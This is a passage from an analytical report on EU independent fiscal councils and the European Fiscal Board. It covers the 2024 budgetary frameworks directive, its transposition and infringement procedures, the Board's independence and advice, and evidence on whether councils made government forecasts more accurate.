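If loose wording were the main cause, the councils should be similar where Regulation 473/2013 was specific and different where it was vague. This is partly true. The Regulation required councils to be able to communicate publicly, and nearly all can do so freely. Its wording on resources was vague, and budgets vary enormously. It did not mention external evaluation, and most councils have never had one. The ban on instructions fits less well, since the Regulation stated it clearly and only half of the councils have it in national law. (Euro-area governments may have seen no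 need to repeat a rule that already applied directly.)

*Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (Grevesmühl, 2025) also supports this explanation. Most countries already met some of the stricter standards that the EU adopted in April 2024, but virtually every country still had to act on others, particularly where the requirement was new. Governments seem to have adopted few safeguards before EU law required them.

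But the wording cannot explain why Spain's council has 67 staff and Germany's has less than one, because both countries had to follow the same texts. Czechia was bound by neither the Regulation nor the Fiscal Compact when it legislated for its council in 2017, yet it gave the council a separate budget and a ban on instructions. That council now has 12 staff, almost twice the EU median. The Commission attributes part of the size of AIReF, Spain's council, to the country's decentralised government, which gives it many budgets to examine, although Germany is also a federation and a larger country.

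The Commission also cites national tradition, which explains well why law and practice differ in the north. Councils that existed before the EU legislation tend to rely on unwritten rules, so those in Denmark and Sweden can lack basic legal safeguards and still have few complaints about access to information. Tradition explains differences in resources less well. Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and the fiscal section of its High Council both predate the European rules, but the bureau has about 48 staff on fiscal-council tasks and the section has two. Spain, Portugal and Slovakia had no comparable tradition, yet they built some of the best-resourced councils in the EU.

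The remaining explanation is political will, but this argument easily becomes circular, because a large council may be the only evidence of the government's commitment. Pressure from the debt crisis is not a sufficient explanation either, since Ireland, Greece and Cyprus were all in serious trouble and have councils of four to eight staff.

A better test is whether governments carry out what they have already promised. Belgium's governments have left the 2018 decree largely unapplied. The obstacle is political, because the federal government and the regions cannot agree on who should pay. Spain is harder to classify because its governments have let AIReF grow into the largest stand-alone council in the EU, yet it still has trouble getting data from the ministries.

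## The 2024 reform and its common standards for councils

The councils asked for firmer rules well before the EU adopted any. In February 2016 their association, the Network of EU IFIs, published a position paper on minimum standards and how to enforce them. The Commission included part of what they proposed in a draft directive of 6 December 2017, which would have moved the substance of the Fiscal Compact into ordinary EU law. The Commission could then have taken a government to court over a missing or badly designed council without waiting for another government to sue.

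The draft would also have required states to ensure that councils met minimum conditions in practice as well as on paper. The Network of EU IFIs' *Completing Europe's Economic and Monetary Union* (2018) welcomed this but also asked that councils have the same right to information as members of parliament, central banks and audit courts, in real time and free of charge. The Network wanted an EU institution to check regularly whether governments were meeting their obligations, and national laws to set out how and when a government must answer its council. It was more cautious about the proposal that councils judge whether budget targets were adequate, which it said needed further discussion. Such a judgement comes close to the political choice about debt that Calmfors and Wren-Lewis wanted to leave to elected politicians.

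Governments never adopted the draft. The Network had also argued that sound national councils were a precondition for any drastic reform of the EU's fiscal rules. The EU changed both on 29 April 2024, when it adopted new rules built around the net expenditure path and a directive on national budgetary frameworks.

### What Article 8a requires

*Council Directive (EU) 2024/1265* (2024) inserted Article 8a into the 2011 Directive. The article applies to all 27 member states, so it adds most to the obligations of the six that do not use the euro: Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden. Denmark and Romania had already accepted independent monitoring under the Fiscal Compact, but the other four were bound only by the 2011 Directive's vague duty. In the euro area, Regulation 473/2013 still applies alongside the new article.

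| Subject | Regulation 473/2013 | Article 8a (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | Euro area | All member states |
| Instructions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Members | Nominated for experience and competence | The same, through transparent procedures |
| Resources | Adequate | Adequate and stable |
| Information | Appropriate access | Adequate and timely access |
| Macroeconomic forecast | Produce or endorse | Produce, endorse or assess |
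| National budgetary framework | No provision | Assess its consistency, coherence and effectiveness |
| Parliament | No provision | Take part in hearings when invited |
| External evaluation | No provision | Regular, by independent evaluators |
| Government's response | No provision | Comply, or explain publicly within two months |

The first two paragraphs of the article require a basis in national law and allow a state to have more than one institution, so Austria, Belgium and the other countries that divide the work can keep doing so. The third requires members to have experience and competence in public finances, macroeconomics or budgetary management. It has no rules on term length, reappointment or dismissal by the government. Malta's finance minister could therefore keep deciding whether council members get a second term, as long as the procedure was transparent.

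The fourth paragraph contains the safeguards. Resources must be enough for "any type of analysis" within a council's tasks, which should make it harder for a ministry to fund only a short opinion on the forecast. The requirement that resources be "stable" is also new, but the Directive does not specify who sets the budget or what a council can do if the government cuts it. Timely access to information is an improvement for councils that receive figures only after they have had to publish, but it falls short of the Network's request for the same right of access as an audit court.

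The clearest addition is external evaluation. The European Court of Auditors had found four gaps in the earlier law, and Article 8a closes only one of them, the lack of external evaluation. It does not specify how often evaluations must take place or who chooses the evaluators.

The fifth paragraph of Article 8a lists the tasks. Besides those in the table, a council must monitor compliance with the national fiscal rules, unless this is "performed by other bodies" that have functional autonomy. Such bodies don't have to meet the article's safeguards. The Regulation of 2013 still protects them in the euro area, but a government elsewhere could give this task, the most sensitive one, to an office with weaker guarantees than the council has. The article also allows a council merely to assess the forecast, which is less demanding than the Regulation, although euro-area states remain bound by the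 stricter version.

### A wider duty to answer

The sixth paragraph of Article 8a extends the duty to comply or explain beyond corrections and escape clauses to assessments of the macroeconomic forecasts, the national rules, the budgetary framework and the tasks that councils perform under the EU's fiscal rules. This is probably the most useful change for a council that its government ignores.

The two-month deadline is long relative to the budget calendar. If a council criticises the forecast on 10 October, the finance ministry has until 10 December to explain itself. By then the draft budget will have been in Brussels for eight weeks, and parliament may have finished much of its debate. Austria's response in 2024 would have missed even this deadline. The Directive also sets no standard for the quality of the explanation. A minister could repeat the Irish answer of 2016 and cite the Commission's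 milder verdict, and the council would have to persuade the public that this did not address its criticism.

The reform only partly closes the gap around budgetary forecasts. A council need not examine them before parliament votes, but an independent body other than the forecaster must now evaluate both the macroeconomic and the budgetary forecasts afterwards and publish the result. The evaluator should notice if a ministry regularly overestimates revenue, but the government's duty to act after four years of significant bias still covers only the macroeconomic forecasts. For revenue forecasts, the government only has to take the evaluation into account "appropriately".

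The Directive also leaves the question of standards open. It requires the Commission to report every five years on the councils' capacity and tasks "with a view to explore minimum standards", which the Network had requested eight years earlier. A separate review of the Directive's effectiveness is due by the end of 2030. The Network had wanted recurrent monitoring of each government's compliance. A report every five years is a slow substitute, because a council can lose its staff or access to data in a single budget round.

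### Opinions on the multi-year plans

Under Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* (2024), a government may choose whether to ask its council for an opinion on the macroeconomic forecast and assumptions behind the path in its medium-term plan. The request is optional even though these assumptions affect several budgets and would seem an obvious thing to check independently. A government that asks must give the council enough time, and it attaches the opinion, if available, to the plan it sends to the Commission.

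Similarly, a government may debate its draft plan in parliament before submitting it, but EU law does not require this. It must, however, consult civil society, employers and unions, and regional authorities. Gordo, in *The implementation of the revamped European fiscal rules*, counts the limited involvement of parliaments and independent institutions among the weaknesses that may keep the reform from having lasting results.

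Article 8a also refers to other provisions that give councils possible tasks when a government revises its plan, when the results for the past year are available, and during an excessive deficit procedure. These tasks too depend largely on a request. A council can comment without one, as eight councils did on compliance with the path in 2026, but it may then have a weaker claim to the ministry's data.

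From 1 May 2032 councils must issue the opinions on the plans, "provided that they have built up sufficient capacity". In practice the duty takes effect later, because plans are due only every few years. Each new plan is due by 30 April of the last year of the plan in force. A country whose first plan runs from 2025 to 2028 must therefore submit its second by April 2028 and, if that one also lasts four years, its third by 30 April 2032, one day before the duty begins. Unless the country obtains an extension or revises its plan, the first compulsory opinion would accompany its fourth plan, in 2036. A country with five-year plans starting in 2025 would reach that point in 2034.

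One reasonable argument for waiting is that a council as small as the fiscal section of Belgium's High Council of Finance might lack the means to prepare a proper opinion, and a superficial one would give the government's assumptions undeserved credibility. The Regulation also lets a government submit its plan without the opinion if the council does not deliver it within a reasonable time.

A government has a large influence on whether the council that checks it ever meets the capacity condition. A finance ministry that does not want an opinion from its council can keep the council small. Article 8a offers some protection, because a state that never gives its council enough resources for its tasks is breaching the Directive. But Article 11 does not specify who decides when capacity is sufficient. The European Commission intends its five-yearly stock-takes to help with that judgement, and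 the next is due by the end of 2030, sixteen months before the duty starts. Staff numbers alone will not show whether a council has enough capacity, since even AIReF lacked the information to assess the whole of Spain's plan in 2024.

### The larger role proposed in 2023

The Commission had proposed a considerably larger role for councils in April 2023. Its draft directive would have required them to produce or endorse budgetary forecasts as well as macroeconomic ones, along with the debt projections behind the government's medium-term plans, and to monitor compliance with the EU's fiscal rules as a standing task. Under the accompanying draft regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)240* (2023), the Commission would have calculated a spending path for each country with debt above 60% of GDP or a deficit above 3%. The national council would have had to assess whether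 the government kept to its path, whereas the final law lets the government decide whether to request that assessment.

National governments made the cuts to the directive. They adopted it through the Council of the European Union, under a procedure in which the European Parliament gives only an opinion, so finance ministers made the final decision on rules for the bodies that check their own ministries. Parliament could amend or reject the regulation but agreed to the optional wording.

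The condition in Article 11 suggests one reason was that many councils were too small for the work, and that concern was justified. Governments also stood to lose some control over their revenue estimates and debt projections. This probably played a part too, though it is an inference from their position, not a documented motive. The councils lost most on debt projections, because the spending ceilings depend on them.

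### After the deadline

States had to put the Directive into national law by 31 December 2025. Most governments only had to amend existing laws, and the European Commission's *Interim Progress Report on the implementation of Council Directive 2024/1265/EU* (2025) shows how far they had come by the previous spring. About a third of them considered most of the safeguards already covered, while more than a third thought they still had to act. Very few had a law requiring external evaluation. More than a third also reported unfinished work on tasks that dated from the earlier legislation, such as monitoring the national fiscal rules. (The Commission based the report mainly on what governments told it and did not check whether their laws conformed.)

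The councils gave their own views around the deadline in the winter edition of the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026). Eleven were satisfied with their country's progress, 12 saw some progress but not enough, and two saw none. Most had been closely involved in preparing the changes, but four had not been involved at all. The councils and their governments broadly agreed on technical points but differed more on independence, information and resources. In these areas, the councils were less confident that the new safeguards would be enough for their additional work.

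On 30 January 2026 the Commission opened infringement procedures against 15 states that had not fully transposed the Directive. The Commission's *January infringements package* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Romania and Slovenia. Each received a letter of formal notice and had two months to reply and complete its legislation. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can send a reasoned opinion, the next step towards the Court of Justice. The Commission had opened 17 such procedures at the same stage of the first transposition, in January 2014.

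The list is a poor guide to which councils are in trouble, because the letters concern missing national measures under the whole Directive, including its provisions on accounting, statistics and climate risks. Ireland received one despite its well-established council, while Germany, with its tiny advisory board, did not. Neither did Spain, which had told the Commission that its existing legislation covered all the amendments on fiscal councils, although AIReF still has trouble getting data. A government that declares its law sufficient can avoid this first stage of enforcement, and the Commission will find the problem only when it compares the law with the Directive or, better, with what the ministries do.

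The European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026) was more critical than the Commission. The Board, an EU-level advisory body that reviews how the fiscal rules are applied, asked the councils to assess progress in their own countries. Some governments had made genuine efforts. Others had done only the minimum or had not yet done anything, and some had not published a draft by April 2026. Councils blamed political hesitation and slow bureaucracy. A few learned of the changes to their own mandate only when the bill reached parliament.

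The Board also found that the subject had received little attention outside specialist publications. This is more serious for a fiscal council than for most public bodies, because a council has little power beyond publicity. A government that quietly writes a weak law faces no political consequences. The Board wants closer monitoring of countries with partial or unclear measures, and more effort to close gaps in access to information. Both recommendations go back to the Network's 2018 request for someone to check what happens in practice as well as what the law says.

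### Finland moves its council

Finland used the transposition of the directive to reorganise its institutions, and the councils' association feared that this would reduce the independence the directive was meant to strengthen. The National Audit Office did several of the tasks that EU law assigns to a fiscal council, while the Economic Policy Council, a group of academic economists, evaluated the government's economic policy more generally. A draft act on the management of public finances proposed to redistribute the tasks between the two bodies.

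In October 2025 the EU IFI Network's *Statement on the draft government proposal on the management of public finances* (2025) objected to the risks in this plan, though Sweden's council took no position. The Network accepted that the Economic Policy Council was effectively independent, but pointed to its financial, institutional and personnel ties to the finance ministry. An audit office has no such ties to the ministry it examines. The Network asked for full independence from the government in all three respects and for standards no lower than those under the existing arrangement. It also wanted legal safeguards against future interference, because good relations with the present ministry would not protect the council from a later one.

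The transfer went ahead, and the Economic Policy Council has since endorsed its first government forecast. This strengthened the country's oversight of forecasts, because the previous arrangement had provided only for an assessment. It is harder to judge from one endorsement whether oversight also became less independent. The connections that worried the Network would matter most if the council wanted to refuse a forecast or asked for more staff.

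## The European Fiscal Board and its relation to the national councils

National councils check their own governments, but the Commission has wide discretion in assessing how closely each country has followed the EU's fiscal rules. The European Fiscal Board reviews how the Commission uses that discretion. Its five part-time experts advise the Commission and, since 2024, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet. The Board started work in 2016 with a much narrower mandate than its sponsors had proposed.

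### From the Five Presidents' report to a Commission decision

In June 2015 the presidents of the Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB), the European Parliament, the European Council and the Eurogroup published the Five Presidents' report, a plan for completing the monetary union. According to *The European Fiscal Board's first report* (Dermine and Fromage, 2017), the presidents hoped that a fiscal board would improve compliance with the rules, inform the public debate and strengthen the coordination of national budgets.

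Governments supported the Board for different reasons. According to *The European Fiscal Board* (Tesche, 2021), Germany and the Netherlands believed the Commission was reluctant to enforce the rules and wanted somebody to watch it. Italy and others feared another instrument of austerity. They accepted the Board because it would also advise on the fiscal stance of the euro area as a whole, and such advice can call for more spending as well as less.

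The Commission created the Board by a decision of 21 October 2015, which needed no vote by governments or Parliament. The Commission could therefore write most of the mandate itself, and it left out much of what the presidents had envisaged, as the European Court of Auditors showed in 2019:

| Subject | Five Presidents' report | Commission decision of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| National councils | Coordinate their network | Cooperate with them |
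| National budgets | Give opinions on draft budgets, multi-year plans and their execution | No such task |
| Publications | Opinions whenever the Board considers them necessary | An annual report |
| Commission's response | Explain any departure from the Board's view | No duty to explain |
| Independence | Same standard as national councils | Members act independently, but the Commission appoints them and controls the budget |

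In November 2015, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, who had signed the report as president of the Eurogroup, was still arguing for a stronger body. He wanted "a big European sister of the national fiscal councils" outside the Commission, which would assess draft budgets before the Commission gave its political opinion. Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, wanted to take every task that required impartial judgement away from the Commission. Under Dijsselbloem's plan, the public could have distinguished the expert assessment from the political decision. That would have helped in cases like Ireland's in 2016, when the minister answered the national council by citing the Commission's milder verdict.

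The Commission appointed the first members in October 2016. The chair was Niels Thygesen, a Danish economist who had sat on the Delors committee that planned the monetary union.

### How the Board works

The European Commission's *Call for expressions of interest* (2024) asked for about 40 days of work a year from the chair and 20 from each of the other four members. That makes about 120 days, a little over half a full-time post. Members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and the Commission pays them by the day as special advisers. The Board meets in private about once a month. It tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by simple majority.

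The secretariat, a unit in the Commission's Secretariat-General, therefore does most of the detailed work. In 2019 it had a head, five economists and an assistant. The median national council has about as many staff but covers only one country. The secretariat's head is Martin Larch, whose study with Jonung documented the bias in official growth forecasts. The secretariat also maintains public databases on compliance with the rules and, since 2025, on the accuracy of official forecasts.

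The Board's annual report has traditionally appeared in the autumn and evaluated how the EU applied its rules in the previous year. The 2018 report, for example, found that the budget policy the Commission had recommended for the euro area in autumn 2016 was inappropriate, because the recovery had turned out stronger than expected. Tesche uses this example to explain the drawback of judging policy in hindsight, which is that the Commission can reply that it did not yet have the later data. But if the Board published its own assessment during the budget round, governments could quote either the Board or the Commission, depending on which suited them.

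Around the middle of the year the Board also advises on the fiscal stance for the following year, which means whether national budgets taken together should stimulate demand, restrain it or leave it unchanged. In Lane (2026), in *The next decade of the EU’s economic governance framework*, the ECB measures the stance by weighting each country's structural adjustment by the size of its economy:

euro-area stance = sum of (country's share of GDP × change in its structural balance)

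Suppose countries that produce 60% of the euro area's GDP improve their structural balance by 0.5% of their own GDP, while the rest let theirs worsen by 0.75%. The euro area's fiscal stance is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0, or neutral. It would also be neutral if the first group loosened by 0.5% and the second tightened by 0.75%, but this would be much riskier if the first group had high debts. Tesche quotes the Commission economist Marco Buti, who observed that when the euro area did achieve an acceptable overall stance, it was with the "wrong distribution between countries".

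The Board may therefore have to recommend that countries with low debts spend more while others cut back. Dermine and Fromage point out that the Stability and Growth Pact can oblige a country to reduce its deficit but not to spend a surplus. Such advice has no legal force, and Germany and the Netherlands reject the concept as a way of steering national budgets from above.

The Board's third task is to give advice on request. Jean-Claude Juncker, then Commission president, made the first request in 2019. The Board has also commented at other times, for instance supporting the suspension of the normal budget limits during the pandemic.

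### What changed in 2024

Until 2024, the Commission could rewrite the Board's mandate or abolish the Board by changing its own 2015 decision. Article 24 of Regulation 2024/1263, the law that introduced the net expenditure path, now sets out the Board's tasks, size and appointment procedure. The Commission can propose changes to these, but only Parliament and the Council can adopt them. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2115* (2024), which replaced the 2015 decision, sets out the practical details.

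The new law also allows the Council to request the Board's advice on applying the Pact, including on whether to extend the general escape clause, which lets all countries depart from their spending paths in a severe downturn. Before 2024 the Board advised only the Commission, whose work it was supposed to review. The secretariat must tell each institution without delay about requests from the other. The Board must also publish all its reports and advice, so neither institution can keep the advice it requests private.

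The Commission still chooses the members, but it must first send its list to Parliament and the Council and give them a month to comment. In March 2025 Parliament's economic committee backed the Dutch economist Pieter Hasekamp as chair by 41 votes to 5, according to Agence Europe's *Dutchman Pieter Hasekamp appointed Chair of European Fiscal Board*. The Commission consulted the national councils, the ECB and a group of finance officials before renewing the first Board's mandate in 2019, but none of them appears in the 2024 decision's appointment procedure.

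The first members appointed under the new procedure took office in April 2025, almost six months after the old members' mandate ended on 19 October 2024. The Commission did not invite applications until 7 August 2024 and gave candidates 45 working days to apply. It then had to hold interviews and consult Parliament and the Council, so a gap was almost unavoidable. The Board had no members while the Commission and the Council dealt with most of the first medium-term plans under the new rules, when an independent opinion would have been especially useful.

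Two of the five new members have led national fiscal institutions. Hasekamp, the Board's chair, also directs the Dutch CPB, and George Kopits was the founding chair of Hungary's fiscal council. Their experience should help the Board understand what the councils need, but Hasekamp's two posts could cause a conflict of interest when the Board assesses Dutch budgets or the role of national institutions. The 2024 decision leaves the Board to deal with any conflict involving its chair.

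### How independent the Board is

The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2019 that the Board had produced independent opinions despite its weak position inside the Commission. It attributed this entirely to the people on the Board. The law of 2024 has overtaken some of the auditors' criticisms but not others:

| Finding in 2019 | Position under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|
| The Commission can change the Board's rules alone | It can still change practical details, but not the tasks in the Regulation |
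| The Commission appoints members for short, renewable terms | Same terms, after consulting Parliament and the Council |
| No rules protect members from dismissal | The 2024 decision adds none |
| The Board has no budget of its own | The Commission still pays its members and expenses |
| The decision provides only for an annual report | The Board must publish all reports and advice |
| The Commission can ignore the Board without giving reasons | The 2024 decision adds no duty to explain |

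In the auditors' survey of national councils, 87% rated the Board's analysis as good, 10% as average and 3% as poor. But 53% thought the Board had limited independence, while 47% considered it fully independent. A council can value the Board's analysis and still doubt its independence, since the Commission appoints its members and pays their staff. The survey predates the new law and the current members, so it cannot show how the councils see the Board today.

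The auditors recommended that the Commission review the Board's mandate and explain publicly whenever it did not follow the Board's assessments. The Commission had already rejected the second idea in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that national councils monitor national policy, whereas the Board advises the Commission and does not monitor the EU's budget. It repeated to the auditors that "a strict parallel" cannot be drawn between them.

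The Commission is right that the EU budget is outside the Board's remit, but the Board evaluates how the Commission applies the fiscal rules to member states, much as a national council checks how a ministry applies them. In *The European Fiscal Board*, a set of questions and answers, the Commission also argues that an independent body cannot take fiscal decisions because the EU treaties give that power to other institutions. This is a good argument against a veto but not against a duty to explain, which would leave every decision with the Commission. The Commission defended comply or explain on these grounds in 2012, when it wanted governments to accept the principle.

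Tesche instead attributes the Board's design to the Commission's self-interest. During the debt crisis, governments gave new powers to institutions outside the Commission, such as the European Stability Mechanism. Tesche argues that the Commission feared losing more authority to a stand-alone fiscal watchdog, so it created a board that depended on it for money, staff and information, and whose respected economists would add to its credibility. As evidence, Tesche cites that the Commission bypassed member states when it wrote the mandate, and that the Board supported a common euro-area budget facility, which the Commission had long wanted.

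The first piece of evidence is stronger than the second, since many economists favoured a common facility for their own reasons. Tesche also suggests that the Board criticised the Commission's use of discretion in its 2018 report partly to convince national councils that it was not too close to the Commission. This claim is hard to test. If both agreement and criticism fit the theory, the Board's published opinions cannot refute it. Tesche accepts that the 2018 report is inconclusive, and found no evidence that the Commission had punished the Board for it.

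The Board had been critical from the start. Its first annual report, in November 2017, described the Commission as standing "between an independent executive agency and a political government". Dermine and Fromage thought the report eased doubts about the Board's independence, at least as long as Thygesen was chair. The change of members in 2025 was therefore a useful test of its independence, and Hasekamp's Board has continued to criticise the Commission openly. A future Commission could still appoint more cautious people. The careers of the secretariat's staff may also depend on the institution they help to assess.

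### Why the national councils refused coordination

The Five Presidents had wanted the Board to coordinate the national councils. Some economists imagined a European system of fiscal councils modelled on the system of central banks, with the Board at its head. The main argument for this was that the Commission, the Board and some thirty councils all interpret the same rules in their own way, a problem that the economist Xavier Debrun, later a member of the Board, called the "cacophony of voices".

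The councils were not persuaded, partly because many had existed for only a year or two in 2015 and were still establishing their independence at home. As national institutions, they were meant to make the fiscal rules seem less like orders from Brussels to voters, and taking guidance from a unit inside the Commission would have defeated that purpose. The proposed coordinator also had weaker safeguards than EU law required of the councils, which would have had no say in its decisions.

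The 2015 decision limited the Board's role towards the councils to cooperation. This slightly complicates Tesche's account, because this narrower mandate suited both the councils and the Commission.

The councils founded the Network of EU IFIs in 2015 to work together. Any independent fiscal oversight body in the EU may join, and one of the member councils chairs it. In 2019 the Network announced that it would move its secretariat to Brussels, where the think tank CEPS would host it. The Board belongs to a different group with a similar name, the EU Network of IFIs, which the Commission set up in 2013 and chairs.

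The Network describes itself as a platform for exchanging views and expertise and pooling resources. Its best-known product is the *European Fiscal Monitor*. The secretariat surveys the members and writes the report, and an editorial board drawn from the councils reviews it. The report gives small councils a cross-country comparison that few could produce alone. In the winter 2026 edition, the Network of EU IFIs reported that 90% of councils saw defence spending as an important fiscal risk. The Network also publishes position papers and defends members under pressure, as it did over Finland's reorganisation.

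The Network is a voluntary association, so it cannot make its members agree, and it does not try to impose a common reading of the rules. It therefore leaves Debrun's problem largely unsolved. It also cannot protect a council from its government, which is one reason the councils became more open to European help. According to Tesche, they had seen governments cut the budgets of critical councils or restrict their access to information. This prompted them to request minimum standards in 2016, only a year after they had warned that the Board must not undermine their role.

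The Board has offered national councils some support. In March 2018 it published a statement backing the Danish Economic Councils over the planned move of their secretariat to Horsens. This was unusual because the Board's mandate did not explicitly include defending national councils, and Denmark is not in the euro area. The relocation went ahead anyway. The Board could draw attention to the problem, but it could not stop a government willing to accept the criticism.

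In 2019 the Board held a workshop on how to make councils effective and included a section on minimum standards in its annual report. The auditors had criticised earlier annual reports for describing the councils' problems without proposing solutions. Tesche thought the Board could go further and inspect national councils against agreed standards if it became more independent. The Board came close to this role in 2024, when it carried out an external evaluation of the Danish Economic Councils. Regular inspections would need more staff, and they would also need common standards, which the 2024 directive only asks the Commission to explore.

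The Commission still works more closely with the councils than the Board does. Its economics department runs the yearly survey of councils and meets them twice a year. When a council wants European support, the Commission may therefore know more about the council's situation than the Board does, but the Commission also has to stay on good terms with the council's government.

### The 2019 assessment and the 2024 reform

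The Board has probably had the most influence on the design of the fiscal rules. In its first annual report, it argued that the rules would work better with fewer targets and a stronger focus on debt. In its 2018 report, it proposed a detailed plan that would keep the 60% debt ceiling as the medium-term goal, add a practical rule for reducing debt above that level, replace the many exceptions with a single escape clause, and strengthen sanctions.

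In 2019 Juncker asked the Board to assess the rules the EU had adopted during the debt crisis. Thygesen presented the assessment to finance ministers in Helsinki that September. Most liked the idea of simpler rules but did not want to reopen the legislation. The French minister, Bruno Le Maire, warned of a "difficult, long and uncertain debate". The Commission nevertheless drew on the Board's recommendations in its own review of February 2020. Tesche sees this as the Commission using the Board to find out what governments would accept before taking a position itself.

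The reform came five years after the assessment and followed some of the Board's ideas. The EU now has one main indicator, the net expenditure path, and a country's debt level has more influence on how much it must adjust. But the 2024 rules include national escape clauses as well as the general one, so they are less simple than the Board wanted. By 2017, IMF officials had made similar proposals for a single debt goal and a single target. The Commission also accepted the need for simpler rules. The Board helped make the case for reform, but it is impossible to say how much of the final design came from its work.

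The reform did much less for national councils. Lane, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, told the European Fiscal Board's tenth-anniversary conference in December 2026 that governments had accepted little of the Commission's 2023 proposal on national councils and left the councils' core role "broadly unchanged". In 2023, the ECB had called for a larger role for independent bodies.

### The 2025 annual report

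The European Fiscal Board's new members published their first annual report in October 2025 (European Fiscal Board, 2025). They found that governments had used unexpected revenue and the savings from expiring energy support to increase current spending in 2024, although the economy was growing and unemployment was at a record low. The Commission and governments were busy preparing for the new rules at the time, and this left a "fiscal surveillance gap". Hasekamp told journalists that the new rules "could have got off to a better start" (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*).

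In its report, the Board particularly criticized how the first medium-term plans were drawn up. Governments had negotiated them with the Commission one by one, and outsiders could see little of the process, so one country could not easily tell whether another had received easier terms. The Board feared this would weaken the joint character of EU surveillance. It also noted the limited formal role of national councils and new kinds of discretion in the excessive deficit procedure. It asked the EU to make the process more open and predictable.

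Hasekamp presented the report to the commissioners before publication and to Parliament's economic committee in January 2026, and the Council sent it to national delegations the day after it appeared. But this did not oblige anybody to respond. In November 2025 the European Commission declared that the reformed framework was "now fully operational", although Hasekamp had said a month earlier that key elements were still under discussion. National councils' opinions on the assumptions behind the medium-term plans remain optional until 2032.

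It is harder to tell whether the Commission followed the Board's advice on the budget stance for 2026. The Board had recommended restraint, leaving aside the increase in military spending (Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area*). The Commission later proposed a "broadly neutral" stance (Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through European Semester budgetary process*). This may be consistent with the Board's advice, although it sounds looser, because restraint in other areas combined with more spending on defence could also produce a roughly neutral total.

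### Enforcement and energy support in 2026

The European Fiscal Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (March 2026) described the Commission's approach to assessing compliance as "mechanical" and found its formal labels hard to interpret without further explanation. Spain's control account for 2025, which the Commission published a few months later, illustrates the difficulty because it combined a breach of the annual threshold with a small cumulative credit. The label "compliant" alone does not show the public whether a government kept to its path, stayed within the margin of tolerance or benefited from an escape clause.

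Alongside this criticism, the Board asked for rigorous enforcement. It warned that governments were interpreting the defence clause broadly and urged them to plan for permanently higher military spending before the clause expires. It also saw early signs that some countries were raising their spending paths when growth was better than expected and lowering them when it was worse, which can fuel a boom or deepen a slump.

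The Commission was still using these labels in November 2026, when it judged eight of 17 draft budgets for 2027 compliant, including those of France and Italy, and found Germany and Finland "at risk of non-compliance" (The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages* (2026)). The Board had published a second report on the medium-term plans on 21 September, covering progress in 2025 and the outlook for 2026. By mid-November it had listed no separate annual report for 2026 on its website, so the two reports on the plans seem to have taken over at least part of the annual report's role.

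The Board and the Commission disagreed more directly over energy. On 4 May 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said that governments should use the flexibility already in the rules. Less than a month later he announced that governments could, without breaching the rules, spend up to 0.3% of GDP a year for three years on making their economies more resilient to energy shocks. Moller-Nielsen (2026) reported in *El cambio de sentido de la economía europea* that the Commission did not explain the change. The allowance equals the annual threshold in the control account, and for a country with a GDP of €500 billion it comes to €1.5 billion a year.

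The European Fiscal Board (2026) argued in its 10 June advice for 2027 that widening the escape clauses "sends the wrong signal". It expected the euro area's deficit to reach 3.5% of GDP in 2027 and its debt to exceed 90%, and recommended that countries keep to their agreed spending paths. It also said that any energy support should have a clear end date, go only to vulnerable households and businesses, and be fully offset by savings or new revenue. The Board noted that broad support during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023 had continued long after prices returned to normal.

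By September Dombrovskis was calling for "targeted and temporary" energy support and asking countries to meet the targets in their medium-term plans (The Brussels Times' *EU braces for slower growth amid rising debt concerns and climate shocks* (2026)). This is close to the Board's advice, except that the Board also wanted governments to offset the cost. Dombrovskis had already been urging budget discipline in May, so the similarity does not show that the Board changed the Commission's mind. The Board also published its objections only after the Commission had announced the new allowance. The Commission may ask for the Board's advice before widening a national escape clause, but the Board's mandate does not require it to.

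## Whether the councils have changed forecasts and budgets

A council can affect forecasts first. If it also persuades the government to follow the fiscal rules, deficits and eventually debt should be lower than they would have been. Its influence weakens at each step, and debt also depends on growth, interest rates and emergencies such as a pandemic, so an effect should be easiest to find in forecasts and hardest to find in debt.

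### More accurate forecasts

Jankovics and Sherwood compared growth forecasts in ten of the older member states from 2000 to 2007, before most councils were set up, with those from 2014 to 2016. This left out the financial crisis. In France, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, the government made the forecasts in both periods, and a council assessed them in the second. Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had independent forecasters throughout and served as a control group.

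On average, the six governments' forecasts were slightly too optimistic in the first period and slightly too cautious in the second. The control group's average error was close to zero in both. The typical size of the six governments' errors, whatever their direction, hardly changed. Jankovics and Sherwood still see a gain in accuracy because the deadline had moved from December to April, which left governments with about six months' less information when they forecast the next year.

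The second period contains only 18 forecasts by the six governments, so if growth in one country beats its forecast by five points in a single year, the average moves by almost 0.3 points. Governments also tend to forecast more cautiously in bad times, and Jankovics and Sherwood accept that the slow recovery may explain more of the change than the councils do. Comparison with the control group cannot rule this out, because its forecasters were already independent and their record does not show how a finance ministry without a council would have behaved after the crisis.

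IMF research from 2018 used much more data: over 300 growth forecasts by 27 EU countries since 1999, and about as many forecasts of the primary balance, which is the budget balance before interest payments. In a simple comparison, growth forecasts were just over 0.1 points less optimistic in years with a council, and forecasts of the primary balance were about 0.7% of GDP less optimistic. The researchers then allowed for lasting differences between countries, events that affected every country in the same year, debt, the business cycle and the strength of the fiscal rules:

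| What the researchers measured | Estimated change with a council | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about growth | −0.34 percentage points | Not significant |
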